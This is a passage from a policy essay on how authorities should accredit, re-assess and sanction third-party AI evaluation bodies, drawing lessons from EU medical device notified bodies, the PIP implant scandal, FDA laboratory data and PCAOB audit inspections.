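The body then has to extend its range. Adding 40-hour tasks of the same type is similar to adding a pesticide to an existing laboratory test. A flexible scope could allow it if the body measured how long people need to complete the tasks and confirmed that its tools still worked. Testing ten agents together is more like adopting a new analytical technique, because the body would need a way to follow several agents at once and stop them all if one got out of the practice network. An accreditation body should watch it do this with a released model before extending the scope.

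### How narrow should the entries be?

Narrow entries like these let a developer see whether a body is suitable and let an assessor show that a particular job was outside the body's scope. But the entries go out of date quickly. If time horizons on cyber tasks doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated for its own tasks, and Model A were the strongest model available, new models would pass the 12-hour limit in less than four months. UKAS normally asks for the paperwork for a flexible scope at least three months before it assesses the body. If an authority took as long over each extension, the body would have to apply for the next one almost as soon as it received the last.

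The body could allow for growth from the start by using longer tasks. To cover a year's growth from 6.5 hours, it would need tasks that take people about 45 hours, more than a normal working week. These are expensive to build and to time. The authority could also approve changes faster by following BELAC, which can approve small changes closely related to existing work without assessing the body first, then examine them at its next visit.

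Narrow entries also make the scope longer. Four risk areas, three access levels and three kinds of system give 36 combinations, even before methods and capability are included. A body with a dozen employees could not have a separate specialist for each, and EA notes that customers already struggle to understand long technical scopes.

A broad scope entry such as "cyber capability evaluation" lets a body start testing a new kind of agent on the day of its release, when the results are most useful. But it gives weak bodies the same freedom, and an assessor who objects will find it hard to say which limit they have broken. Broad entries are safest for bodies with staff who can validate new methods, but those staff may leave.

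EA allows a scope to combine fixed and flexible parts. For an AI evaluation body, the tasks and elicitation tools should be flexible, because an evaluator that needed permission to change them might keep using an outdated tool to stay within its scope. The kind of system and the upper capability range are better candidates for fixing, since a change in either can make the body's earlier validation irrelevant. Broad specialist endorsements for auditors, such as one for cybersecurity, would still need these two limits.

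A published upper limit would also help the authority. If several bodies reported that the same new model had exceeded their ranges, the authority would know that their tests had fallen behind and could review those bodies early.

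## How often should a body be re-assessed?

Most accreditation bodies re-assess on a fixed calendar, whether or not anything has changed in the field. The standard they follow, ISO/IEC 17011, limits an accreditation cycle to five years and the gap between on-site assessments within it to two years. Each interim assessment covers a sample of the scope. The accreditation body can also assess a laboratory early, for example after a complaint or a major change there.

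A laboratory that measures lead in water will probably need much the same skills at the end of a five-year re-assessment cycle as at the beginning. Certifiers of medical devices face faster change. The European Union's rules for them are a useful test of re-assessment at fixed intervals, because the EU has already lengthened the interval once and may soon replace it. The rules grew out of a scandal in which a certifier visited a factory often but checked too little.

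### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade kind. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The fraud came to light in 2010, after the French regulator noticed from doctors' reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

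PIP had appointed a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

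The Court held that EU law at the time did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to stay alert and take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The Court left the claim for damages to the German courts.

Eight visits in about ten years is more than ISO/IEC 17011 requires of accreditation bodies. One or two more visits of the same kind would probably not have exposed the fraud, because PIP always knew when the inspectors were coming and the inspectors did not look at the silicone or the invoices for it.

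TÜV Rheinland was checking a manufacturer, which is one level below an authority checking a notified body, but the scandal also raised doubts about the authorities. The law already let notified bodies make unannounced visits, but they hardly ever did. An authority that had looked closely at its notified bodies' work could have noticed this long before 2010.

### What joint assessments found

In 2012, the Commission and the member states agreed that national authorities would re-assess the notified bodies that certified high-risk devices. By the end of the year, nearly all the countries concerned had reported doing this and confirming the designations. At least eight also required corrections or limited a body's scope, and one body asked to give up its designation.

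In early 2013, the EU also began sending in joint teams made up of the national authority and assessors from other countries and the Commission. By May 2014, they had examined a notified body in 22 of the 23 countries that had one. The European Commission reports that the teams found between five and 20 failures to meet the requirements in every assessment, and major failures in about half of the countries. The most common problems concerned evidence of staff qualifications, reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence and the sampling of technical files. One body lost its designation entirely, and several others stopped work during 2013 before a joint assessment of them was announced.

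Only five of the 22 bodies had made unannounced visits to manufacturers. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so in their contracts or other terms but had never used it, so an assessor who read only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong with those bodies.

The teams found many faults soon after the national authorities had confirmed the designations, so the outsiders seem to have noticed problems that the national assessors had missed or tolerated. The comparison is rough, because the joint assessments also covered some bodies that dealt only with lower-risk devices. The teams also found weaknesses in some of the national authorities, and at least one country quickly improved its authority's capacity and competence as a result.

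*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) made joint assessments compulsory. In a later summary, the European Commission concluded that these assessments had helped authorities interpret the criteria consistently and had clarified what notified bodies were expected to do. But the Commission was judging its own programme, and a list of corrected faults does not prove that the bodies' later decisions were better.

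### A shortage of notified bodies

In 2017, the EU adopted a stricter law on medical devices, which required every notified body to apply for designation again. *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020), a set of Commission slides, shows that in December 2020, less than six months before the law took effect, only 18 bodies had been designated under it, compared with 49 under the old rules (excluding those in Turkey).

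Most of the difference was due to a backlog of applications. Of the 49 existing bodies, 44 had applied, and many were waiting for an assessment or for approval of their plans to correct faults. By December 2025, there were 51 designated bodies, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). In the meantime, manufacturers had struggled to get their devices certified, and the EU had repeatedly postponed the deadline for older devices to meet the new rules.

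An authority that re-examines every AI evaluation body as soon as models change should let the bodies keep working while they wait, unless it has a specific reason to doubt one of them. If it had six bodies, could assess only two at a time, and suspended the others until their turn, it might have too few evaluators just when developers were releasing the new models.

### Article 44 and its changing interval

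Article 44 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) covers the monitoring of notified bodies after designation. The national authority must re-assess each body at least once a year, with an on-site audit. It must also watch the body's staff audit a manufacturer, review samples of the body's assessments and follow up complaints. It can make unannounced visits. The body must tell the authority within 15 days about any change that may affect its ability to do the work.

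The 2017 law also required a joint team to carry out a complete re-assessment three years after designation and every four years after that. It let the European Commission change this interval, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/502* (2022) raised it to five years from March 2023.

The Commission lengthened the interval mainly because of the shortage. Longer intervals would give authorities more time to deal with new applications and notified bodies more time to certify devices. The Commission said yearly monitoring would continue, but it did not cite evidence that a body stays competent for five years as reliably as for three or four. An authority can still carry out the complete re-assessment early if the body asks or the yearly checks raise concerns.

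In December 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing complete re-assessments. A joint team would carry out the yearly assessment at least every second year. The team would consist of the national authority and, normally, two outside experts. At least one expert would represent the Commission and coordinate the team.

| Rules | Yearly check | Joint assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 law | Re-assessment with an on-site audit | Complete re-assessment after three years, then every fourth year |
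| Since March 2023 | Re-assessment with an on-site audit | Complete re-assessment every five years |
| December 2025 proposal | Assessment, with an on-site audit "where necessary" | A joint team does the yearly assessment at least every two years |

The European Commission describes this as tighter oversight, and a body would indeed face more joint assessments, at least five over ten years compared with two at present. But the proposed text no longer guarantees that anyone will visit the body's offices. The "where necessary" condition seems to apply to the joint assessments too, because each counts as that year's assessment. Assessors would still have to watch the body's staff at work in a manufacturer's factory and review a representative sample of the body's files.

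When the Commission proposed to end complete re-assessments under the 2017 law, the EU had little experience of them. Only about 18 bodies had held their designation for five years by then. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the proposal before it becomes law. Notified bodies were still asking for changes in April 2026.

### The notified bodies' objections

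Team-NB, their association, set out these objections in *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), to which about 50 experts contributed. Team-NB welcomes the end of the five-year re-assessment. It argues that over such a long gap, different authorities' interpretations of the law can diverge, and the re-assessment then comes as a shock. But it thinks a joint assessment every two years would be too much.

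Part of the objection is about money and staff. Under the proposal, a body would have to pay fees for its own monitoring, and some bodies pay none today. It would also have to prepare documents, keep dates free and explain its systems again to each new team. With 51 bodies, joint assessments every two years would mean about 25 a year across the EU, compared with about ten under the five-year rule. The staff who host these assessments would often otherwise be assessing devices.

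The more serious problem is how long the follow-up to a visit takes. Team-NB says that corrective work after a joint assessment often takes more than 12 months, and that disagreements over it can remain unresolved for more than two years. If the next team arrived before the body had settled the last team's findings, the body would be stuck in what Team-NB calls a "perpetual CAPA loop" (corrective and preventive action).

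Notified bodies have an interest in lighter oversight, and one of their complaints looks overstated. Team-NB says joint assessments would come on top of existing surveillance, but under the proposed text the joint team would do that year's assessment, so the body would not face two. The complaint about delays is harder to dismiss. The proposal gives assessors 30 days to respond to a body's plan for correcting faults during its first designation, but sets no such limit for later monitoring. Adding one might reduce the backlog more than a longer interval between assessments would.

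Team-NB offers two alternatives. In the first, the national authority would continue its yearly checks, and a joint team would assess a body only for a specific reason, such as a major systemic fault, a large extension of scope or a substantial change in the organisation. In the second, joint assessments every two years would replace national surveillance, and the national authority would intervene only for such reasons. The second would avoid more duplicated work, but the national authority could become less familiar with the bodies it is responsible for.

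### Frequent visits and thorough visits

A simple calculation helps to compare these arrangements. Suppose a body loses its competence at some random moment between two visits. The visits are T years apart, and each has a chance q of revealing the problem. On average, the problem then remains hidden for:

T × (1/q − 1/2) years

If every visit reveals the problem (q = 1), the average delay is half the interval between visits. Each visit that misses the problem adds T years. The chances in this table are assumptions.

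| Interval between visits | Chance that a visit reveals the problem | Average time it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 80% | 9 months |
| 2 years | 80% | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 95% | 2.8 years |

A superficial visit every year does worse than a very thorough one every five years, and much worse than a fairly thorough one every two. The formula even overstates how well superficial visits work, because it treats each one as an independent chance to find a fault. In practice, an assessor who follows the same checklist every year is likely to miss the same fault every year, as TÜV Rheinland's inspectors did at PIP.

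An authority with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between frequent visits and long ones. It may lose more than it gains if it cuts a five-day visit to one day so that it can come every year. For an AI evaluation body, the best use of the time is probably a practical exercise, such as a proficiency test or an evaluation that the assessor watches, because either is more likely to reveal lost skills than an interview about procedures.

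### Unreliable data from American device laboratories

In the United States, manufacturers often pay outside laboratories to test a medical device and then send the results to the FDA. Under the agency's voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), FDA-recognised accreditation bodies check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and the agency's own specifications, and the FDA then decides whether to admit each laboratory. The scheme mainly covers tests of electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a material harms the body). A manufacturer that uses an ASCA laboratory can usually submit a summary of the tests.

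In February 2024, the FDA warned device manufacturers that it was receiving a growing amount of unreliable data from outside laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some of the results were fabricated or copied from applications for other devices. The agency said it could not authorise devices whose applications relied on such data. The warning concerned outside laboratories in general, so it does not show how accredited ones perform.

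The FDA is well placed to notice copied results because it can compare data from many laboratories. A European authority that reviews a sample of one notified body's files is less likely to see that two bodies have reported identical figures. Relying on accreditation could weaken the FDA's check if manufacturers send only summaries, because the FDA would have less to compare.

An AI authority could combine the two. If every evaluation body sent the authority full results in a common format, it could compare several bodies' scores for the same model within days of a release. A body whose scores were repeatedly far below the others' would warrant a visit before its next scheduled one.

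### Calendars and the speed of model change

Device certifiers have at least had years to adapt between major changes. In their 2026 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can do, were doubling about every 3.6 months. After m months at that rate, they would have grown by a factor of:

2<sup>m/3.6</sup>

METR's earlier estimate was slower, at one doubling every 131 days. The table applies both rates to the usual intervals between assessments.

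| Interval | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 48-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 16,000-fold |

The five-year figures show that a body could be working with completely different models at the end of a cycle, but they are not forecasts. If the best model had a horizon of ten hours, 100,000-fold growth would give it a horizon of a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person on such a task. The two rates also give five-year figures that differ by a factor of more than six.

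The growth also does not mean that an evaluator becomes ten times less competent in a year. Its statisticians and biologists still know their subjects, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the rate may not apply to other risks. But the evaluator's test tasks are directly affected. If its hardest tasks are H times as long as the best model's time horizon, the model's successors will catch up with them after about:

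3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(H) months

Tasks four times as long as the horizon would stay useful for about seven months, and tasks ten times as long for about a year. If the next visit were two years away, the body would need tasks 100 times as long to be safe until then. With a horizon of ten hours, each task would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The body could not afford to build and time many of them.

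Assessors therefore can't realistically visit often enough to keep a body's tests up to date, so the body has to replace them itself, several times between visits. When assessors visit, they learn more from asking how it did this than from checking whether its current tests are good enough. They could ask for every task the body has added or retired in the past year, with the reasons and dates. A body that had changed nothing in that time would need to justify this, even if it had kept all its staff.

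The assessors' knowledge also goes out of date, so a joint team could include someone from another country's AI institute who tests current models. European joint teams already borrow assessors from other national authorities in this way.

### Renewal triggered by events

An alternative to more frequent scheduled reviews is to review a body after particular events. Brundage and colleagues propose event-based reviews for the findings of AI audits. They suggest deep assessments once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, and extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Automated systems would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a deployed model's settings.

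Under what Brundage and colleagues call "live certification", each certification would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and define in advance which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certification would be marked or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. They point out that aviation already works partly like this, since an organisation whose activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply for an amended certificate. They also acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

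The same idea could apply to the evaluators. An authority could list the assumptions behind each designation. For a body that tests AI agents for cyberattack skills, these might be that at least two people can lead the tests, that the hardest tasks are at least four times as long as the best model's time horizon, and that the body has passed its latest proficiency test. If one of these stopped being true, the authority would mark that part of the body's scope as "under review" in the public register and leave the rest unchanged.

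There are four obvious triggers:

| Trigger | Who would notice first | What an assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| New class of model | The body, when a model solves most of its hardest tasks | Whether its new tasks and tools work on a released model |
| Loss of key staff | The body | Whether the remaining staff can do the work without help |
| Missed hazard | The developer, users or another evaluator | Whether the body could have found it with the tools and access it had |
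| Failed proficiency test | The test organiser | What caused the failure, followed by a second test |

A missed hazard is the most convincing sign that something is wrong with a body, but it may come to light very late. PIP's implants ruptured for some time before the French regulator saw a pattern, partly because doctors seem to have reported only some of the cases. Developers may be just as slow to report that an outside evaluator missed a dangerous capability, especially if the favourable result had helped them release the model.

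An authority can learn of the loss of key staff on the day it happens, but only if the body reports it. Article 44's 15-day limit would be a reasonable model for the reporting deadline. A small body might be tempted to say nothing if it expected to lose work during the review. The authority could reduce this temptation by keeping the first step small, such as a half-day exercise for the remaining staff. It could also find some unreported departures by comparing the names in successive evaluation reports.

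A new class of model affects every body at the same time, so re-assessing each of them separately would recreate the European queue. The authority could instead announce the change, give all the bodies the same practice model and deadline, and then visit only those with poor results.

### Avoiding constant review

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and those who re-assess evaluation bodies could make the same mistake. If developers released 15 major models in a year and each release triggered a four-week review, the reviews would take 60 weeks. The body would have no time left to evaluate models, which would damage its skills.

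The definition of each trigger therefore strongly affects how often a body is reviewed. Suppose a body has five specialities, with two different people qualified in each, and each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If any departure triggers a review of that speciality, the body can expect about 1.8 reviews a year. If a review starts only when both people have left, it can expect one every five years. The second rule is more convenient, but it lets a speciality depend on one person without a review. A compromise would be to require a report when the first person leaves, and a review if the body has not found a replacement within three months.

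Some failed proficiency tests will be false alarms too. In the earlier example with ten flawed and five clean models, a competent body that took the test twice a year would fail by chance about once every five or six years. A body that fails should therefore take a second test before a full re-assessment.

An authority could also combine reviews. If a body lost a specialist in March and a new class of model appeared in May, one visit in June could cover both and count as that year's assessment. The authority would need a deadline for closing each set of findings, or AI evaluators could end up in the same loop that European notified bodies fear.

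Triggers cannot completely replace scheduled re-assessments, because skills can decline without any event. Team-NB makes a similar argument about medical devices, where the Commission also wants to end the five-year limit on certificates. It objects that the renewal review is when someone checks whether a product still matches the state of the art or has gradually drifted from its approved design. Notified bodies earn fees from these reviews and welcome the end of their own five-year review, but the argument is sound and applies to evaluators too. A body whose staff have all stayed and whose tests still produce plausible scores may never set off a trigger, even if its methods are two generations old. Somebody still has to visit it at regular intervals, ideally with a new model and a few hard tasks to try.

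## When should a designation be withdrawn, and by whom?

An authority that finds an evaluation body has lost skills can usually choose among several measures. The mildest is corrective action, in which the body keeps working and fixes the fault by an agreed date. The authority can also restrict the body's scope, so that it stops doing one kind of work. Suspension stops all its work temporarily, and withdrawal ends the designation. Delay lets a weak body go on issuing reports, but acting too quickly may leave nobody to do the tests.

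### From correction to withdrawal

In the European Union's medical device law, the text in Advisera's *Article 44* requires the national authority to record every failure it finds at a notified body and to check that the body corrects it on time. Under Article 46 of the same law, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2017, failing to make the necessary corrections is itself a ground for restricting, suspending or withdrawing the body's designation. A body can therefore lose its designation over a fairly small fault if it does nothing to correct it.

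A suspension may last at most a year, and the authority can renew it once. A restriction seems milder but could keep a body out of a field for longer. Article 46 applies the full designation procedure to any extension of scope, so a body would presumably have to go through that procedure to regain lost scope. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*, a 2024 analysis of notified bodies, found that some designations had taken more than two years.

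If an AI evaluation body's cyber team were suspended for a year, it would return to models with time horizons about ten times as long, at the rate METR reported in November 2026. Before lifting a suspension, the authority should therefore test the team on a current model and check that it has corrected the original fault.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, also uses publicity as a penalty. When its inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not dealt with it satisfactorily. In September 2026, the board published previously private parts of two inspection reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The delay gives a firm a strong incentive to fix the problem before its clients learn of it. A year of secrecy would be too long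 in AI, because a developer might hire the same evaluator for several releases in that time.

The authority's response should depend partly on whether the body is honest about its problems. If a body loses its only biologist and reports it, the authority can suspend its biology work until it hires another. Withdrawing the designation would encourage other bodies to hide staff departures. A body that conceals the loss and keeps issuing biology reports deserves harsher treatment, because the authority can no longer trust what it says about its other work. California's SB 813 covers concealment better than a reported loss of staff, since most of its six grounds for suspension concern misconduct.

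### What happens to certificates already issued

Older European law had no specific rules on whether a certificate stayed valid when the body that issued it lost its designation. CMS's *MHRA updates guidance on withdrawal of notified body services (UK)* describes how the British regulator filled the gap with guidance that let manufacturers keep selling devices while they moved to another body. Article 46 now has detailed rules:

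| Event | What happens to existing certificates |
|---|---|
| The body closes by choice | They can stay valid for nine months if another body accepts responsibility in writing and completes a full assessment in that time |
| Suspension or restriction | They stay valid if, within a month, the authority confirms that there is no safety issue and sets out a timetable for correcting the problem. Alternatively, it can confirm that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime and state whether it can still look after the existing ones |
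| Withdrawal | They stay valid for nine months if the manufacturer's national authority confirms that the devices are safe and another body accepts immediate responsibility |
| The body should not have issued the certificate | The authority requires the body to suspend or withdraw it |

After a withdrawal, the new body has 12 months to assess the devices, but the certificates last only nine. The manufacturer's national authority can extend them three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months.

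The body must tell the manufacturers concerned within ten days of any of these sanctions. The authority has three months to report on how the sanction affects the certificates. The authority must also make sure that somebody keeps the body's files and that other authorities can see them. A new body can use the files to save time by finding out what the old one tested, and investigators may need them to find out which certificates were unsound.

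The EU's AI Act has almost the same rules for bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. Under Article 36, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications*, the authority must also consider risks to fundamental rights before it lets certificates continue, and must hear the body's side before imposing a sanction. Article 36 sets no maximum length for a suspension, so an authority could leave a body suspended for years without deciding whether to withdraw its designation.

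### Does a cleared model need testing again?

When a body loses its designation in the EU, another body usually has to reassess the high-risk AI systems it certified before the provisional period runs out. Frontier models have no such certificates. SB 813 does not mention earlier reports by an organisation that later loses its designation. Under the bill, an audit is relevant evidence in court if the auditor followed a recognised standard, whether or not the auditor still has its designation.

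A sensible rule would depend on what went wrong and when it started:

| What went wrong | Reports in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber specialist left in March | Cyber reports since March | Another body repeats the cyber tests |
| The elicitation software had a fault | Every report that relied on it | Someone reruns the tests with working software |
| The body invented results | All of them | Another body tests every model still in use |
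| The body had no work and gave up its designation | None for this reason alone | Retest only if the methods are out of date |

In the first two cases, the main concern is reports in which the body found nothing wrong. If it reported that a model could not break into a practice network, nobody can be sure that a competent team would have agreed. A finding that the model did break in still stands after the specialist leaves, provided the body kept the transcript.

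Nine months is also too long to wait for a retest of a widely used frontier model. The AI Security Institute estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, which suggests that another body could do a first check within a month, then decide whether the model needs a deeper evaluation. The retest can check the first body's work only if the developer has kept the version that body tested. If only the current version is available, the second body cannot tell whether a different result means that the first body missed something or that the developer changed the model.

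An AI authority would need stricter rules for files than a device authority, because an evaluator's files may include dangerous biology questions, confidential details of a model and ways around its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside evaluation. A body that loses its designation should hand over its records, and on the same day developers should cancel any access to models that it no longer needs.

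### How often authorities withdraw designations

Public figures on notified bodies are hard to interpret. By June 2024, the European database listed 126 designations under the EU's old directive on medical devices, according to AgencyIQ. Fifty were active, two were suspended and 74 had expired or been withdrawn. The database combines bodies that an authority removed with those that left by choice or let their designation lapse, so the total of 74 doesn't measure how severe the regime was. BSI's British arm was the first body to receive a designation under the new law, in April 2019, and lost it less than a year later because of Brexit, which had nothing to do with its competence.

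A better figure, though an old one, comes from the joint assessments that followed the breast implant scandal. The assessment teams found major failures, but by May 2014 only one body had lost its designation entirely. Several others had stopped work before a team arrived. Scrutiny may therefore remove more bodies than formal withdrawal does, because a weak body can stop work voluntarily.

When a body leaves, its customers need another one. Medtech Insight's *Can A Device Remain On EU Market When Its Notified Body Ceases* reported that regulators were acting to keep hundreds of devices from unnecessarily leaving the market. Some of the bodies had failed assessments, while others lacked the resources to meet tighter requirements. The measures protected patients who needed the devices, but some products might have remained on sale with no notified body overseeing them.

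An AI authority could avoid the confusion in the European figures by publishing the reason for each departure. It should at least distinguish loss of competence, misconduct, lack of work and voluntary closure. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall in the number of evaluators means the authority is strict or the business is unprofitable.

### The PCAOB's inspections

The PCAOB, set up after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, inspects audit firms and publishes the results, so there is much more evidence about its work than about the work of most overseers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains that the board must inspect firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Six firms currently face annual inspections.

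Inspectors do not check every audit. They choose most of them by risk and a few at random. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

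| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results elsewhere are worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in about half of the inspected audits at eight mid-sized firms in 2024, compared with 39% across all firms. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported a rate of 66% among auditors of brokerage firms in 2025.

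BDO's case suggests that a bad result need not lead to removal. Inspectors found deficiencies in 25 of the 29 BDO audits they examined in 2023, and in ten of 29 two years later. If these figures are sound, the firm improved a great deal without losing its right to audit.

The latest figures are open to some doubt. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's from 2024 to 2025 only once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17%, not 8%. The article suggests that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can challenge a draft report, and the four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier.

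The author admits that this is speculation, because the process is secret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. BDO had also improved by 26 percentage points in the reports of March 2025, almost a year before the board's new chair took office, so lenient new leadership cannot explain the whole trend. The calculation about chance also holds only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years. If they chose safer ones in 2025, the rate could have fallen without better auditing or any interference.

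Deficiency rates therefore can't settle whether inspections improve audits, because inspectors decide what counts as a deficiency. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings are not meant to be a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The center represents the audit industry, but its warning is fair because the sample is chosen mainly by risk. Comparing inspected firms with similar ones that inspectors cannot reach gives better evidence, as does counting how often companies later have to correct their accounts. The evidence is firmer for a narrower rule requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which this requirement improved the results, and Illinois already applies it to AI auditors.

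The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it, but it is weaker. In 2025 the House voted to eliminate it, but the Senate removed the provision from the bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. According to Canadian Accountant, the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, and the fee that funds it fell by 18.4% to $306 million.

In June, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the PCAOB's new chair had set out plans to overhaul inspections. In September the board eased its quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). But by November it had also created five specialist enforcement units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

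### Who should oversee AI evaluators?

Proposals for outside assessment of AI differ widely on who should be in charge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists proposals for private verification organisations, a single semi-independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect the companies more than the public. The arguments are particularly clear for four of the possible overseers.

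Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could fine auditors and revoke their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies and auditors for the same specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that its inspectors have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would be expensive but would detect lost skills much better than reviewing the first auditor's files.

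The paper also proposes tiered accreditation. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and some would add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The overseer could then easily impose a partial sanction, such as removing a biosecurity endorsement while leaving the rest of the accreditation in place.

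The PCAOB's recent history shows a serious risk in this model, which is that an overseer can lose its board and part of its budget in a change of administration even though its legal duties stay the same. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove board members, that funding come from diverse sources, and that people from outside both industries hold a large share of the seats. These measures would make it harder for one government to capture the overseer, but they would also require governments to agree on what AI auditors should do, which could delay the whole scheme.

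The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would go further and stop developers from choosing their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. The paper argues that developers' safety claims still depend on their own tests or on vendors they select. It also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors under federal oversight should do more of the technical work.

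Having the clearinghouse assign evaluations would help keep bodies competent as well as independent. It could give each body enough work to stay in practice, and occasionally send the same model to two bodies to compare their results. If it doubted a body's competence, it could give that body fewer or easier jobs before there was enough proof to suspend it. But the clearinghouse would need to know each body's strengths, because sending a biology evaluation to a cyber specialist is worse than letting a well-informed developer choose. The federation's worry about political influence on agencies also applies to the clearinghouse, since the government would oversee it directly. And a developer that dislikes its assigned auditors could choose not to opt in.

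A state agency has an advantage because California has already given one the job. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a flexible framework that will ensure verification organisations have suitable expertise and credible methods. It follows a recommendation for independent evaluation from the governor's expert panel. The agency can start without waiting for Congress. According to the text from CalMatters, the companion law, AB 1405, also lets the agency refer an auditor's violations to the Attorney General.

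BSA objects that SB 813 does not require minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. It wants California to rely instead on national and international accreditation, and notes that an international committee has published more than 20 AI-related standards. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, but the gaps it identifies are real. Accreditation would fill only some of them, because the general standards for laboratories and certifiers do not deal specifically with AI, and an accreditation body would also have to find AI experts. The agency could require accreditation for general matters such as record-keeping and add its own practical test of AI skills.

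The fourth possibility is a government AI institute, which would probably understand the work best because its staff test models themselves. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The American equivalent, CAISI, has made voluntary testing agreements with developers, although the government narrowed its focus to national security in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pools as industry, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

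An institute that both tests models and judges other testers has a conflict of interest. If a private body reports that a model is dangerous after the institute has cleared it, the institute would be judging a critic of its own work. One solution is for the institute to run the practical tests of evaluators and publish how it marks them, while a separate agency hears the body's objections and decides on a sanction. This would also suit California's agency, which could use the institute's results without building its own laboratory.

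### Keeping the overseer competent

Any of these overseers could fall behind in the same way as the bodies it supervises. Accreditation bodies address this through peer evaluation, in which a team from other countries' accreditation bodies examines each one's procedures and watches its assessors assess a real laboratory. An accreditation body that does badly can lose its place in the international arrangement under which countries accept one another's accredited results, so it has a reason to take the criticism seriously.

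For AI, staff from the British and Singaporean institutes could watch California's agency assess a verification organisation. They might ask the agency's assessors to identify weaknesses in the organisation's evaluation of a recent model, then compare the answers with their own. If the assessors failed to notice that a low score came from a broken tool, the agency would need better assessors before it assessed other organisations.

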